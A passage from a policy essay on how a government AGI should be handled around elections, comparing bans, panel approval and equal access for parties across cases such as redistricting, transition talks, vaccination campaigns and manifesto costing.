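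Redistricting is one of several uses for which equal access might work better than a ban. Forethought makes a general case for giving the public access to an AI's strategic abilities, such as planning, forecasting and political judgement, where possible. It argues that wide use of these abilities seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe and would often benefit society. Where public access would be too disruptive, it recommends that developers share the abilities with a smaller group that includes auditors and "representatives from all political parties", and give its members the same level of access as the head of state. If that is impossible, the group should at least see records of how others use the system.

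Forethought makes one main exception, for persuasion so powerful that giving it to everyone would destabilise society. This matters for elections because an AGI that argues with voters one at a time is one of the things a campaign would most want. Giving four parties equal access to it would be fair to them, but each voter would then face four persuaders that never tire, which might be miserable.

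Forethought also points out that a ban on a dangerous ability needs safeguards that nobody can bypass, because anyone who did would be the only person with that ability. A president who had the draft's restrictions removed would be the only candidate with the state's forecasts. If all candidates had equal access to the forecasts, the president would gain much less by cheating.

British opposition parties already have limited access to the government's expertise. Since 1964 they have been able to talk to civil servants before a general election, which prepares them to govern but does not help them win. Catterall's *Handling the transfer of power* links the arrangement to Labour's unfamiliarity with office after 13 years in opposition. The Institute for Government's *Access talks with the civil service* explains that ministers have no right to know what the participants discuss. Civil servants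 may ask about the implications of the opposition's plans but should not give advice about policies.

An AGI could offer a more useful version of these talks. Each party could have a private workspace where it could ask how a ministry is organised, how long a new benefit would take to set up, or which laws it would have to amend to carry out a plan. The same model would serve every party, and no minister could read another party's questions. The law should fix the start date, because in Britain the prime minister decides when talks begin, and the time available has varied from 51 days in 2017 to 16 months. Labour asked for talks repeatedly in 2018 and early 2019 but had to wait until October 2019, two months before the election.

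Joint approval suits cases where the right answer depends on facts that a rule can't specify in advance, such as the strength of evidence of foreign interference. How well it works depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose each member of a five-person panel, judging independently, approves a justified request nine times in ten. The panel will approve the request only 59 per cent of the time if it requires unanimity, but 92 per cent of the time if it requires four votes. If each member wrongly approves an unjustified request one time in five, the four-vote rule still lets through fewer than one such request in 100.

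Five members who all follow the same party leader effectively cast one vote, so they would approve the unjustified request one time in five, or every time if the leader wanted it approved.

The best arrangement is probably a mixture of refusal, panel decisions and equal access. The system should refuse campaign work, because parties can buy tools for that elsewhere. A panel should decide on exceptions and on announcements about interference. Parties should have equal access to the system for preparing for government and for tasks such as the redistricting procedure, where they compete under rules that limit what either can gain.

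### Objections to sharing and to bans

The large parties may agree on an arrangement that keeps newcomers out. Britain's prime minister decides whether smaller parties get talks, and in 2015 David Cameron refused them to the Scottish National Party. The redistricting procedure assumes two major parties, so a third party with 15 per cent of the vote never gets a turn. According to the Government of Canada's *Report on the assessment of the 2021 Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*, before cabinet approved the protocol on election threats, the government shared it with the four parties represented in the House of Commons, a group that excluded any party without a seat.

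Dividing access fairly is difficult too. The European guidelines allow either strict equality or shares based on past election results. If four parties won 45, 40, 10 and 5 per cent of the vote, proportional shares of 10,000 hours of computing would give the largest party 4,500 hours and the smallest 500. A party founded since the last election would get nothing. Equal shares would give each party 2,500 hours, but a governing party could create friendly small parties to collect more. A fair compromise for access to prepare for government would be to give an equal share to every party that gathers enough voters' signatures.

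This objection applies to the panel as well. If each big party appoints its own members, those members can agree to approve each other's exceptions. Choosing members by lot from a list of retired judges and election officials would make such deals harder, though the list would need protection from the parties.

Equal access could also intensify manipulation. US redistricting is a reasonable analogy, since either party can draw favourable maps where it controls the legislature and state law allows it. Stella cites a report that warned of a "two-party doom loop of redistricting". The gains are large enough to keep both parties trying. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, finds that new maps helped Republicans in Texas and Florida in the 2026 House elections, though the one in North Carolina may have backfired. Letting every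 party use an AGI to draw its maps would make the contest more equal, but the maps would be no better for voters.

The same applies to campaign messages, which is the main reason the draft bans them instead of sharing the tool that writes them. Sharing information about how government works carries less of this risk, because one party's understanding of a ministry does not make another party's voters easier to manipulate.

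A ban will move some campaign work to private systems, where the public sees less of it and one party may be better equipped than another. The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) summarises a forecast by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier that AI use would differ by party, with Republicans "poised to exploit the technology". The draft is meant to remove advantages that come from holding office, leaving those that come from a party's own choices and money to campaign finance law.

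A private vendor hoping for a large government contract might quietly lend the governing party an unreleased model. The draft would not apply, because the party would be using no government system. Election law would have to treat the loan as a donation, with a value based on what the party would have paid for the best comparable help. Under the European guidelines, a party that is allowed to use public resources should likewise report the use as a campaign contribution.

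### Other cases the draft decides badly

The common-text rule could lead to deaths if it applied to a vaccination campaign. Suppose measles breaks out 60 days before an election and 400,000 children are unvaccinated. If one common letter persuaded 5 per cent of their parents, 20,000 children would get the vaccine. If letters that answered each parent's particular worry persuaded 8 per cent, 32,000 would get it, so the rule would leave 12,000 more children unprotected.

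Existing guidance does not settle how strict to be. NHS England's *Pre-election guidance for NHS organisations* (2026) says that staff should not circulate any more posters or leaflets promoting contentious policy, except in small numbers on request. If this rule were applied literally to vaccines, any party could stop a campaign by opposing it. The UK government's 2024 guidance is more flexible because it lets senior officials approve a few public health campaigns. The draft could let the health service choose among ten approved paragraphs based on a parent's medical questions. The panel would then have to check ten texts, and auditors would have to confirm that the system was not choosing paragraphs based on how the parent was expected to vote.

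The draft also gives too little protection to rivals accused of crimes. It requires a complaint before investigators can compile a file, but an ally of the minister can easily submit one. If loyal prosecutors then ask the system for everything it can find, the request will look proper. A stronger rule would limit the search to the alleged offence and have the panel compare the case with how investigators treated similar complaints against the governing party. That would slow down genuine corruption cases and make leaks more likely, because more people would know about each investigation.

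Finally, the draft would prohibit the finance minister from using the AGI to cost the opposition's manifesto three weeks before an election, even though the estimate might help voters. The state could instead let every party submit its programme by the same date and publish all the estimates together. Small parties might struggle to supply enough detail, and the governing party would have an advantage because ministries would already have worked out many of its plans. Parties would also campaign on the estimates as soon as they were published, so an error in one could do more damage than any leaflet.
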